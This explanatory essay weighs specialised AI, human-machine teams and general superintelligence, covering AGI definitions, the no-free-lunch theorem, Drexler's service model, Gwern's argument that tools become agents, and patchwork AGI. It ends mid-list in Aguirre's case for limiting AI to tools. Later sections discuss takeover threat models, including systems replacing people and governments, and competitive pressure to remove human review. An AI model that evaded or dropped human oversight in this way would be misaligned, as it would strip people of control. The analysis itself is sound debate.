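# Specialised AI or general superintelligence: the case for each future and what decides between them

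## What narrow, general and hybrid AI mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that builds machines to do tasks that require intelligence when people do them. Narrow AI, or specialised AI, is built to perform well on one task or a small family of tasks, such as playing chess or predicting the shape of a protein. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, though its exact definition is contested. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. A chess program that beats every human player is not a superintelligence, because it is superhuman only at chess.

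METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that several AI companies have said they intend to build AGI. Some researchers and campaigners would prefer many specialised systems. Others favour human–machine teams, a hybrid arrangement in which a person and an AI system contribute to the same decision or product.

### From task-specific programs to general-purpose models

For most of the field's history, an AI system did one thing. Engineers picked a task, built a method for it, and largely started again for the next task. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could only play chess. Machine learning, in which a program derives its own rules from examples, changed how engineers built these systems, but at first it did not widen their scope. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, learned from professional games and then by playing against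 itself. AlphaFold, a later DeepMind system, predicts the structure of proteins. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) attributes AlphaFold's accuracy to training and design choices aimed at that single problem.

The wider scope came with a different way of training. Supervised learning needs examples that people have labelled, such as photographs tagged with their contents, and the labels tie the model to one task. In self-supervised learning, the model predicts one part of the data from another. A language model predicts the next fragment of text from the text before it, so almost any writing can serve as training material. Goldfeder and colleagues credit this technique with the rise of OpenAI's GPT series. A model that has learned to continue text on all kinds of subjects can also translate a letter, debug a program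 or summarise a contract when a user describes the job in words. It is called a general-purpose model because it can do such unrelated jobs without being retrained for each one. OpenAI released one to the public as ChatGPT in late 2022.

Developers then began turning these models into agents, systems that pursue a goal by taking a series of actions in their environment. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes how developers usually do this, by adding "scaffolding" to a large general-purpose model. Scaffolding is the surrounding software that supplies memory, tools such as a web browser, and procedures for reasoning.

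As of December 2026 the strongest AI systems are general-purpose models, and they increasingly act as agents. One example is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. Given a goal, it can fill out forms, update records, research a topic online, and install and troubleshoot software, largely on its own. Such agents are useful but still fail often. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor scored 65.7% and took 75 minutes. It also reports a score of 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a multi-step workflow.

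### Capability, generality and autonomy

An AI system can be "more advanced" in three ways that can vary separately. Capability is how well it does a task. Generality is how wide a range of tasks it can do. Autonomy is how far it chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each step. Anthony Aguirre uses nearly the same three properties in the *Executive summary* of *Keep the Future Human* (2025), an essay that argues for controllable AI tools instead of AGI. For Aguirre, AGI combines high levels of all three, while much existing software has only one or two.

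"Levels of AGI", a 2023 framework by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, separates performance from generality. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) reproduces its definitions of performance as the depth of a system's capabilities and generality as their breadth, meaning the range of tasks on which the system reaches a target threshold. The performance levels compare a system with skilled adults: "Competent" means the 50th percentile, "Expert" the 90th, "Virtuoso" the 99th, and "Superhuman" better than everyone.

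Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate autonomy on a scale adapted from the one engineers use for self-driving cars. It runs from A.0, where the system can act only as a person dictates, to A.5, where it performs all tasks without oversight. At A.2 a person must stay engaged and be ready to take over. At A.3 the system does most tasks alone but needs a person's input for critical decisions, and at A.4 it does everything alone in certain circumstances. Their scale for generality also has six levels. A system at G.1 has mastered one task but can't transfer that skill even to closely related tasks. G.2 covers a family of related tasks, G.3 several different domains, G.4 most human cognitive domains, and G.5 all of them.

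Five kinds of system show how much the properties can vary independently. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel assigned the letter grades for the car and the chatbot. The chess engine has the grades they gave AlphaGo, the most similar system they graded. The grades for AlphaFold and GPT-6 Astra are estimates based on the wording of the levels.

| System | Capability | Generality | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Far above the best human players | G.1: one game | A.3: chooses every move; people start and end games |
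| Protein-structure predictor (AlphaFold) | Set a new standard of accuracy in its field | G.1: one scientific task | A.1: returns a prediction when a researcher asks |
| Self-driving car (Waymo) | Drives in traffic without a human at the wheel | G.2: driving and navigation | A.4: acts alone, with remote help in rare cases |
| Chatbot (ChatGPT-3.5) | Broad but unreliable; users must check its answers | G.3: several domains | A.2: waits for each request |
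| General agent (GPT-6 Astra) | Very strong at hacking and mathematics, patchier at office work | At least G.3 | About A.3: works alone, asks when a missing detail matters |

The car has more autonomy than the chatbot and much less generality. AlphaFold has transformed part of biology with almost no autonomy. A high grade for autonomy is not alarming in itself, since a Go program can have one and still affect nothing beyond its board. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel therefore also grade efficacy, which combines how much a system can change its surroundings with how much those surroundings matter. On a scale that goes up to E.5, AlphaGo gets E.1 and Waymo E.4.

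These grades describe a system in a particular set-up, and changing the set-up can change the grades. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place both ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model they rated with its tools switched on, at G.3 for generality, but they rate Claude one level higher for autonomy. Much of the recent shift from chatbots to agents has come from adding autonomy to systems that were already broad.

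### Three definitions of AGI

Definitions of AGI have multiplied since the 1990s. METR cites an early one from 1997, found in writing on international security, that required systems to be usable in nearly any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Much of the debate now uses three later definitions, which measure different things.

The economic definition comes from OpenAI, whose 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition requires autonomy as well as breadth, but not any particular way of doing the work. It is appealing because employers, workers and governments care about paid work. But it is hard to test, because nobody has a settled list of economically valuable tasks and new ones keep appearing. Goldfeder and colleagues class the definition as impossible to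 assess for this reason. Leaked documents mentioned by Aguirre reportedly tied AGI more directly to money, defining it for the purposes of OpenAI's contract with Microsoft as AI that earns OpenAI $100 billion.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a system that equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in both the breadth ("versatility") and depth ("proficiency") of its mental abilities. The paper takes its ten abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from a century of test results. They include general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning on unfamiliar problems, working memory and the storage of new long-term memories. Each counts for 10% of a total score, and 100% is AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but both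 models scored zero in long-term memory storage. A model with that one gap and perfect marks elsewhere would score 90% and still not count as AGI.

This definition does not cover physical skills, specialised job know-how or economic effects. It also leaves out autonomy, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out, so a system could in principle score 100% without ever acting unprompted. The paper adds that Hendrycks and colleagues do not settle whether performing well when prompted is enough.

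A third approach measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. François Chollet argued for this measure in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), on the grounds that skill is only the output of intelligence and that a developer can produce almost any level of skill with enough practice data or built-in knowledge. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same amount of practice on tasks new to both, the one that becomes more skilled is the more intelligent. A chess engine does badly by this standard, however well it plays. The ARC Prize foundation, which runs tests that grew out of Chollet's work, accordingly defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

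Its current test, ARC-AGI-3, puts a system into unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so it has to explore to work out the rules and what counts as winning. ARC Prize also tried the games on about 500 members of the public and recorded the median number of actions among those who finished each level. In March 2026 it reported scores of 100% for humans and 0.26% for the leading AI systems. Less than six months later, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, where a model carries forward only the notes it writes, and 99.9% in a set-up that preserves its hidden reasoning between requests. In the second set-up it also used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels. ARC Prize still does not call Astra AGI, because the games are closed and predictable, unlike the real world.

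Because three yardsticks are in use, people can look at the same model and disagree about whether AGI exists. When Astra came out, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". Days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI a very poorly defined term, as Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) recounts. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said AGI had arrived. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher who co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, objected in Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) that Huang had offered neither evidence nor a definition. Marcus added that Astra met only one or two points on a ten-point list.

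Some of this confusion comes from the phrase "human level". In *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre observes that people differ enormously at any given kind of mental work, and that an AI can be far above them in one ability and far below in another. Hendrycks and colleagues address the first problem by specifying which human they mean, and the second appears in their results as an uneven profile of abilities. Aguirre sets a much higher bar, defining "full" AGI as a system that performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, which no single person can do. A superintelligence, under Aguirre's definition, outperforms even the combined expertise of humanity. In 2025, Aguirre knew of no example of full AGI or superintelligence.

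### Why "narrow" is disputed too

The word "narrow" is also hard to define. Morris and colleagues gave generality two values, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected that generality comes in degrees, a criticism that the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026) also records. A Waymo car, for example, plans routes, avoids obstacles and follows traffic law, which is more than one task but much less than general intelligence. Any rule that treats narrow systems more leniently has to draw a line somewhere along this range.

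Writers also disagree about how to classify large language models. Most call them general. Hendrycks and colleagues found the models of 2025 narrower overall than an educated adult, though far better at some specific tasks. Kriuk (2026), in the self-published monograph *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, calls them "broader narrow intelligence" because they cover many more tasks than older systems but cannot change their own structure to suit a new problem and still depend on people to configure them. "Narrow" seems a strained term for a model that can draft a contract and debug a program, though these models do depend on human set-up. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that human intelligence is itself specialised, which would leave "general" without its standard example.

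Defining "narrow" by what a system was built to do removes much of the difficulty. AlphaFold is narrow in this sense. A chatbot that a bank restricts to questions about mortgages is a general-purpose model in a narrow product, and the model still has the abilities the product does not use. Narrow systems can also be powerful, as chess engines are, or dangerous, since a self-driving car can kill someone.

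### Three possible futures

In the first future, many specialised systems, each developed for its own field, do most of the important work. Goldfeder and colleagues want this outcome, and would have engineers combine systems where a job needs several. Each system is limited in generality, but it can be as capable as anyone can make it and highly autonomous, as the self-driving car is.

Human–machine teams instead limit the AI's autonomy. A doctor who weighs an AI's suggested diagnosis before deciding on treatment is in such a team, and it matters little whether the AI is a specialised program or a general-purpose model. Tool AI, which Aguirre advocates, is similar. It answers or acts only within limits set by a person, and is designed to stay under that person's control. In futurist writing, "hybrid" can also mean people physically merging with machines, which a human–machine team does not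 require. *Three AI Futures*, in Communications of the ACM, discusses such merging and considers it unlikely.

In a future with general superintelligence, developers accept none of these limits, and one system, or many copies of it, does nearly all cognitive work better than people can. Such a system is by definition highly capable and highly general. It doesn't have to be highly autonomous, but most people who hope for superintelligence or fear it expect it to be, because having a person approve every step would slow it down.

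These futures can overlap, and to some extent the first two already do. Protein predictors, robotaxis and general agents are all in use today. A general agent can call on a specialised program when it needs one, and a person can check the result. So the disagreement is mostly about which kind of system will do most of the work, and who or what will make the important decisions. Superintelligence would make the overlap harder to sustain, because it could by definition do most of the specialists' work and would have little need for a human partner. Specialists and teams might then survive only where they were cheaper or where people insisted on keeping them.

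Predicting what will happen is separate from deciding what should be allowed, and people who favour limits can make different predictions. Aguirre thinks that companies will build AGI soon if nobody stops them, and wants governments to stop them. Goldfeder and colleagues think general intelligence is the wrong target, because a system that spreads its resources over everything will lose to specialised ones.

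## Theoretical arguments about specialisation and generality

The claim that specialised systems will beat general ones rests partly on the "no free lunch" theorem, a mathematical result from the 1990s. If the theorem supports the claim, companies pursuing general intelligence could build better systems by working on one field at a time. A separate dispute is whether AI that can do everything has to be a single general agent, since a large collection of limited services might meet the same demand.

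### The no-free-lunch theorem

In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Wolpert and Macready (1997) asked whether any all-purpose search algorithm could outperform the others across all problems. Search algorithms look for the best option among many, such as the cheapest delivery route. Interest was growing at the time in all-purpose methods that used little knowledge of the problem, including some that imitated natural selection.

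Let X be the set of options and Y the set of scores an option can have, both finite. A problem is a function f that gives every option in X a score in Y. There are |Y|^|X| possible problems, so three options and two scores make 2³ = 8. An algorithm a looks at one option, sees its score, and uses everything it has seen to choose the next, never counting the same option twice. After m looks it has a list of scores, d. The theorem is that for any two algorithms a₁ and a₂, and any list d,

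Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₂)

Here P(d | f, m, a) is the probability that algorithm a produces the list of scores d after m evaluations of problem f, and Σ_f sums that probability over every possible problem. Because the two sums are equal, all algorithms do equally well when averaged over all problems, by any measure of success that depends only on the scores they find.

Wolpert and Macready proved that, averaged over all possible landscapes, an algorithm that climbs hills is no better at finding the highest point than one that descends them or one that picks points at random. A small example shows why, and the same reasoning holds for much bigger problems. Suppose there are three closed boxes, each containing a 0 or a 1, and a searcher who wants a 1 may open two. In two of the eight possible arrangements both opened boxes contain 0, so the searcher succeeds in the other six.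 No rule for choosing the second box can improve on this, because across all eight arrangements, knowing what one box contains doesn't help to predict what the others contain.

Wolpert published a counterpart for machine learning in 1996. If every way of sorting examples into two classes is equally likely, every learning algorithm averages 50% accuracy, the same as guessing, on examples it hasn't seen.

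Wolpert and Macready explained why their no-free-lunch theorem is consistent with many algorithms working well in practice. An algorithm's average performance depends on how well it is "aligned" with the problems it actually meets, some of which are far more likely than others. For example, hill climbing works because real landscapes tend to have slopes it can follow.

### From the theorem to specialised AI

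Goldfeder and colleagues argue that an algorithm performs well by making assumptions that suit its target, so a system built for one kind of problem can make stronger assumptions than a system built for all of them. They add that a developer with a fixed amount of energy must choose between making a lot of progress on a few tasks and a little progress on many. If the number of tasks is infinite, the energy available for each approaches zero.

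Some proponents of specialised AI see a trade-off between generality and performance in biology, where an organism that copes with many environments rarely has the ideal traits for any of them. They see a similar trade-off in machine learning, where training a model on one task makes it worse at another because the two compete for the same capacity. This is called "negative transfer". They therefore expect a system that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry to perform worse at each task than a specialist.

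Goldfeder and colleagues allow an exception for systems that specialise internally. Some large models send each query through only the part of the network best suited to it, and the researchers count this as evidence for their view. But if a single model that handles thousands of unrelated jobs can count as specialised, their argument is about how to arrange the inside of a general-purpose model and is no longer a reason to avoid building one.

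Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who co-wrote the paper, had made the argument more bluntly on a podcast in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun said that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence".

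Universal intelligence, a term from the researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, means acting well in every environment a computer could simulate. No finite system can do that, and Hassabis accepted that any practical system must specialise to some degree around the problems it learns from. He used "general intelligence" to mean an architecture that could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. In his view, brains and today's large AI models both qualify because they are approximately Turing machines, idealised computers that can carry out any computation.

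They also disagreed about chess. LeCun pointed out that people are bad at it compared with machines, because they can't hold enough possible moves in memory. Hassabis found it more remarkable that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have limited time, memory and attention, and so can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. This is a fair reply to the Turing-machine argument, because a cheap pocket computer with unlimited memory could also compute anything computable, and nobody would call it intelligent for that. The reply's weakness is that almost all of the problems people can't handle are ones nobody will ever want solved, so a system could fail at nearly every possible problem and still do every job in the economy.

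Goldfeder and colleagues' proposal is also more general than their paper's title suggests. They want "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", which could learn to surpass people at any task they can do, and learn useful tasks they can't. Progress would mean learning new skills faster. Such an AI would be general by Hassabis's standard, and it resembles Chollet's idea of intelligence as efficient learning. Goldfeder and colleagues reject the word "general" and the ambition of one system that already performs everything well. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, falls between the two camps. In The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*, he describes models whose reasoning keeps getting more general but which still can't learn from experience.

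### What real problems have in common

The no free lunch theorem gives every possible problem equal weight, and almost all possible problems are noise. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) made this objection precise in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces some data. A very short program can produce a million alternating 0s and 1s, but the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly need a program about as long as the list of results. If all strings of a given length are equally likely, the chance of getting one that a program can shorten by k bits is at most 2^(1−k). For a saving of 20 bits, that is about two in a million.

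Compression is closely related to learning. If a model predicts the labels in a dataset better than chance, storing the model and a record of its errors can take less space than storing the labels. So if the labels in a large enough dataset can't be compressed, no model of limited size can learn to predict them. Goldblum and colleagues use this argument to prove their own no-free-lunch theorem. Almost all the datasets in the uniform average contain nothing for a model to learn.

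In a world without regularities, a specialist would do no better than a generalist because it would have nothing to specialise in. The theorem alone therefore can't support the case for specialised AI. Goldfeder and colleagues must also assume that real tasks have structure, and then show that different tasks have different structure.

The evidence suggests that different tasks have much in common. Goldblum and colleagues took neural networks designed for recognising images and trained them on tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, rearranged as pictures. Although the tables had no spatial patterns to exploit, the networks learned from them well enough for the researchers to prove limits on their error rates. In other experiments, GPT-3 gave much higher probability to simple number sequences than to complicated ones, and even untrained language models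 with random settings had some of the same bias. Neural networks seem to be biased towards simple explanations, and data from very different fields tend to have them.

These experiments show that one kind of learner can do respectably in many fields, but not that it beats the best specialist in any of them. They also depend on an assumption about the world, as Wolpert has continued to insist. Cross-validation is the standard practice of choosing whichever method predicts best on data held back from training. According to Finadium's *"No Free Lunch" algos*, a summary of a later Wolpert paper, choosing the method that predicts worst does equally well unless one assumes something about which problems are likely. Goldblum and colleagues assume that simple patterns are common, as anyone who learns from experience must.

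### The bitter lesson

In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued from the history of AI that methods that exploit growing computing power eventually outperform methods that build in human knowledge. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, calls the essay the most programmatic statement of the case for scaling, the strategy of using bigger models, more data and more computing power. Goldblum and colleagues describe a history that fits Sutton's pattern. Engineers once designed by hand the features that a program should look for in an image. Neural networks then learned the features for themselves, with one type of network for images and another for language, until a single type, the transformer, came to be used for most of the work in both areas.

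Goldfeder and colleagues accept the bitter lesson but deny that it undermines their argument. They say that as computing power grows, engineers will need to know less about proteins to build a protein predictor, but the predictor will still benefit from concentrating on proteins. They are right that a general method can produce a narrow system. DeepMind used one learning algorithm, AlphaZero, for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but trained a separate network for each game, and none could play the other two.

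Sutton's history weakens the case for building expert knowledge into AI more than the case for narrow systems. Defenders of general systems must also show that training on one task makes a model better at others. Language models provide some of the best evidence for this, since they learned to translate, summarise and write code from the same training on text.

The lesson is also a generalisation from the past, and some researchers doubt that it will hold all the way to AGI. Bakshi lists 23 requirements for general intelligence, such as a connection between a system's symbols and the things they stand for, and argues that progress on one doesn't carry over to the rest. If that is correct, scaling alone won't produce AGI. Specialised systems wouldn't necessarily win, though, because they could fail to meet the same requirements.

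### When sharing pays

Whether one general system is cheaper to build than several specialised ones can depend on how much their tasks have in common. Suppose there are ten tasks, and each requires the same basic learning, such as understanding language, which costs 90, plus learning specific to that task, which costs 10. A developer who builds ten separate systems pays for the basic learning ten times, so the total is 10 × (90 + 10) = 1,000. A general system needs the basic learning only once, so it costs 90 + (10 × 10) = 190.

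If the proportions are reversed, so that the tasks share only 10 and each needs 90 of its own, ten separate systems still need 1,000 and the general system needs 10 + (10 × 90) = 910. A small amount of negative transfer can eliminate that saving. If interference between tasks adds 15 to what each one needs in the general system, its total rises to 1,060, which is more than the separate systems need.

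| Shared learning | Extra learning per task | Interference per task | Ten separate systems | One general system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 0 | 1,000 | 190 |
| 90 | 10 | 15 | 1,000 | 340 |
| 10 | 90 | 0 | 1,000 | 910 |
| 10 | 90 | 15 | 1,000 | 1,060 |

With n tasks, a shared cost S and an interference cost I per task, the single system is cheaper when (n − 1)S is greater than nI. With ten tasks, the interference cost per task has to stay below nine-tenths of the shared cost. This is easier the more learning the tasks have in common. Eric Michaud and colleagues have begun to test on small networks how far a narrow skill can be separated from the broader ones around it.

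The example also contains the best version of the argument for specialists. If two developers each have a budget of 1,000 and must first spend 90 on shared costs, one who builds for a single task has 910 left for it, while one who builds for all ten has 91 left for each. The extra 819 puts the specialist well ahead on its task if performance keeps improving with spending, but adds very little if returns fall off quickly. Anyone who needs only one task can also get a specialist for 100, and has no reason to pay 190 for a general system unless other users share the cost.

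A developer can also train the shared part once and adapt ten copies of it, one for each task. The ten resulting specialists cost 190 in total, the same as the general system. A large shared cost is therefore a reason to build a general base, but it does not settle whether the products built on that base should be general.

### Services instead of one general agent

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) offered the most detailed account of how specialised systems could together provide general ability. Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, called the model "Comprehensive AI Services". He was responding to earlier writers who had pictured superintelligence as a single agent that pursues goals and rewrites itself to become ever more intelligent.

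Drexler starts from the premise that AI systems perform tasks for people, using limited time and resources. An ideal translation system, for example, might know more about the world than anyone alive, because knowing chemistry helps in translating chemistry textbooks and understanding people helps in translating novels. It would still only translate. Drexler infers that a system can have superhuman knowledge without having large goals of its own. Making the system better at its task would, if anything, narrow its focus, because any computing power spent on other matters would be wasted.

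Building AI consists of tasks such as designing networks, choosing the settings for training and testing the results. If AI can eventually automate all human tasks, it can automate these too, one at a time. Each better tool then helps to build the next, so progress accelerates without any system needing to rewrite itself. The improvement takes place in the research and development process, which stays separate from the products. A translation program, for example, does not need to contain the tools used to build it.

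General ability comes from the collection of services, which includes services that develop new ones. When someone asks for a job that no existing system can do, some services interpret the request and ask questions about it, others propose and build a design, and others test the result and monitor it in use. The collection can keep extending its range in this way, although no single service can do everything. In a talk titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, like the later report, Drexler (2018) explained that the C in the model's abbreviation, for "comprehensive", serves the same purpose as the G in AGI.

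Drexler's account includes agents as products. He calls a self-driving car an agent, for example, because it plans and acts. But he considers it unnecessary to build one agent that has every ability and modifies itself. No particular service needs every ability, and the functions that make an agent general would be just as complicated inside a single system as across separate ones, and harder to inspect.

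Critics had objected that so many separate systems would be expensive to develop. This is the problem of paying for the shared learning, the 90, ten times. Drexler answers that engineers build complex systems by combining components, and can use the same vision or language component in many of them. That would bring the total down towards 190, plus the cost of coordinating the parts. But it works only if the learning that tasks share can be packaged in components with well-defined boundaries, and nobody knew in 2019 whether common sense or a command of language could be.

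At the 2018 talk, an audience member asked whether a system with both general learning and universal competence wouldn't be more useful than separate services. Drexler doubted that training one system on everything was a coherent idea. Organic chemistry, ancient Greek and controlling tennis-playing robots seemed to him to be separate tasks, and he found it hard to see what single reward could cover them all. Predicting the next piece of text later turned out to cover the first two. OpenAI published GPT-2, a language model trained this way, in February 2019, a month after Drexler's report came out.

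### Why tools might become agents

Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that limited systems are unstable even if they work. It replies to Holden Karnofsky, who had suggested that advanced AI would resemble Google Maps. Such a tool works out the best action and displays it, whereas an agent also carries it out. Karnofsky thought that programmers could keep these two steps separate in almost any software, and that this was good for safety. But the separation also means that anyone who has the tool only needs to add the second step to have an agent.

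Gwern argues on economic grounds that people slow machines down. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, limits how much a process can gain when only part of it gets faster. If a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, improving the software can never make the system more than twice as fast. Supervision also takes up a larger share of the total time as the AI gets faster. If an AI takes nine minutes to do a job and a human takes one minute to review it, review is a tenth of the total. If the AI becomes 100 times faster, its part takes about five seconds, but the job still takes over a minute, nearly all of it review. A competitor without the reviewer would finish in about a twelfth of the time.

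The human contribution may also lose its value. In "advanced chess", where people compete with the help of chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most moves themselves, but later players mainly picked from the program's suggestions. Gwern says that by around 2007 games were increasingly decided by human errors, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. He adds that customers want results more than advice, just as a person who asks for directions would usually rather be at the destination already. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* accepts that law and the fear of rare disasters may slow the change or even stop it in places, but argues that the pressure for it will remain.

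The technical argument is that agents will also be more intelligent than tools. An agent can always decline to act, so in principle it can do whatever a tool can do and sometimes more. Choosing actions also helps a system learn. A researcher who chooses each test after seeing the last result can often reach an answer with far fewer trials than one who plans every test in advance. A neural network that can choose its training examples, or how long to compute, benefits similarly.

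This second argument is weaker, because it uses "action" for very different things. A network that concentrates on one part of a photograph has made a choice in Gwern's sense, but has done nothing outside the computer. Developers can let a system make all these internal choices and still have a person decide what happens in the world. The comparison with tools also assumes the agent has enough data to learn when it is better not to act.

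*Tools want to become agents* gives a shorter version of the argument, in which a user asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources available. The most valuable resource may be the AI itself, so the best plan may be to let it act. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, is also shorter and argues more simply that AI companies are deliberately building agents because users want them and the companies can make money from them. It adds that training a system to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent, whether or not its developers intended that.

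Drexler concedes that competition will push people to hand decisions to machines where speed is decisive, as in missile defence or high-frequency trading. He expects strategy to be different, because it unfolds slowly and the stakes are higher. A system that can make excellent decisions can also offer a choice of excellent options, and a leader in a hurry can pick one in seconds. A strategy that people have approved can include very fast responses, as American nuclear planning does. Drexler also expects senior decision-makers to keep their authority, because handing over higher-level decisions brings growing risks for little benefit unless they are highly confident that AI systems will choose as people would want.

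The disagreement therefore depends on which decisions resemble chess. Everyone in a chess game agrees on what counts as winning, so once the program is stronger, a human partner adds nothing. In strategy, people often disagree about the goal or discover what they want only when they see the options, so human judgement remains valuable even if the machine plans better. Drexler's argument is strong for such decisions, but much weaker for the large volume of routine work with clear goals, such as fixing software or processing invoices, where most of the economic pressure Gwern describes falls. Drexler's argument also assumes that leaders can understand the options well enough to choose among them, which becomes harder as the plans become more complicated.

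Language models weakened both positions. They acquired broad knowledge by predicting text that people had already written, without acting on anything, which is evidence against the claim that intelligence requires agency. Drexler pointed this out after GPT-4 came out in 2023, but also admitted having expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, whereas one technology provided many of them. Drexler accepted that this significantly weakened, but did not destroy, the argument that a general agent would be too complicated to be worth building, and thought companies would probably build such agents.

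Drexler still saw the services model in how people use language models. Companies adapt a general model to a particular role with further training or written instructions, and this is easier when the model is more general. In terms of the earlier example, they spend the 90 once and can then make as many specialised models as they like.

Developers have since moved some way towards Gwern's view of learning. After a model has learned to predict text, they now usually train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the behaviour that scores well is strengthened. Much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming came from this stage, because practice at acting made models much better at using the broad knowledge they had gained from prediction.

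### General ability from a network of agents

Drexler described services that people design and connect on purpose. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind have since argued, in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), that general ability could arise without anyone planning it. They call this the "patchwork AGI" hypothesis. Many agents, each short of AGI, would pass work to one another until the network could do everything a person can, just as a research institute can solve problems beyond any single scientist.

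Their example is a financial report. A coordinating agent asks a second agent to search for news and company filings. A third extracts the figures, a fourth writes and runs code to analyse the trends, and the coordinator turns the results into a summary. The group can produce the report although none of its members could do so alone.

Tomašev and colleagues expect a network of agents instead of one dominant system, mainly because of cost. The most powerful models are too expensive for most jobs, so businesses use cheaper ones that are good enough. Even if the powerful models become cheap, a specialised model may still be slightly cheaper. Shared technical standards make agents easier to combine by letting them find and instruct each other. If connecting agents stays difficult, the network will remain sparse and general ability will come later, if at all. If connecting them becomes almost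 effortless, or if someone introduces a much better coordinating agent, general ability could emerge suddenly. The network might even include people, hired for narrow tasks while the network sets the goals.

A network of agents might reach general intelligence without anyone noticing, because no single system in it would have done so. Tomašev and colleagues propose watching for groups of agents that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone, across a wide enough range of subjects to count as general.

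Parts of the argument already look dated. In December 2025 Tomašev and colleagues wrote that most models failed at software tasks that would take a skilled person more than about three hours, and treated such limits as a reason to combine agents. By November 2026 METR was reporting that public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours about half the time. A single agent can now search, read filings and run code, so the financial report no longer needs four agents. The cost argument has lasted better, since a cheaper model can still do the simple parts of a job.

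### What today's agent teams bear out

Developers now often run AI agents in teams. One agent divides up a job, others, sometimes many, work on the pieces, and others check the results. This is close to the organisation Drexler described, with bounded tasks, separate checking, and coordination as its own service. AI research is also being automated as Drexler predicted, piece by piece and within ordinary engineering work. AI writes most of the code at the leading companies, and this did not require any system to rewrite itself in secret.

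Drexler was wrong about the parts of these systems, because the members of a team are often copies of the same general-purpose model with different instructions and tools. Each copy specialises only for the length of a job and could do another member's work on the next one. Dividing the labour does seem to help, as Goldfeder and colleagues would expect, but these teams haven't needed separate models that each know only one subject.

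Gwern's economic prediction has been largely accurate. Companies turned question-answering models into agents that carry out the work, as customers wanted. People still set the goals and approve many of the important steps, so Drexler's distinction between routine and strategic decisions has held so far.

The picture is less clear for the patchwork hypothesis. Tomašev and colleagues foresaw that the agents in a network might be copies of one model, and saw an advantage in this because copies are less likely to work at cross purposes. But copies tend to have the same gaps in knowledge and make the same mistakes, so they don't bring the complementary skills that the hypothesis relies on, except where their tools differ. A thousand copies can search a thousand places at once and finish in a day what would take one copy years. That speed alone isn't a new ability in the sense that Tomašev and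 colleagues propose, which would require the team to solve something that one copy couldn't solve however long it worked.

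## Safety and political arguments for limiting AI to tools

Companies have no strong theoretical reason to stop at specialised systems, and many customers want agents that complete whole tasks. Most people who would limit AI to tools accept both points. They want governments to step in because they think general agents above a certain level of ability would be too dangerous to build, and that tools could provide most of the benefits.

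### Danger where three properties meet

The most detailed case for such a limit comes from Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*. It has five main premises:

1. A system with high capability, high generality and high autonomy could replace people wholesale, and eventually companies and governments. A system that lacks one of these properties can't.
2. Nobody knows how to control such a system. Developers train it instead of writing its rules, so they can't reliably predict its behaviour or read its goals from the billions of numbers inside it.
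3. A system that obeyed its owners would still be dangerous. It would concentrate power in a few hands, automate most office work, and could provoke a war between states that each feared the other would get it first.
4. Tools can provide almost everything people want from AI.
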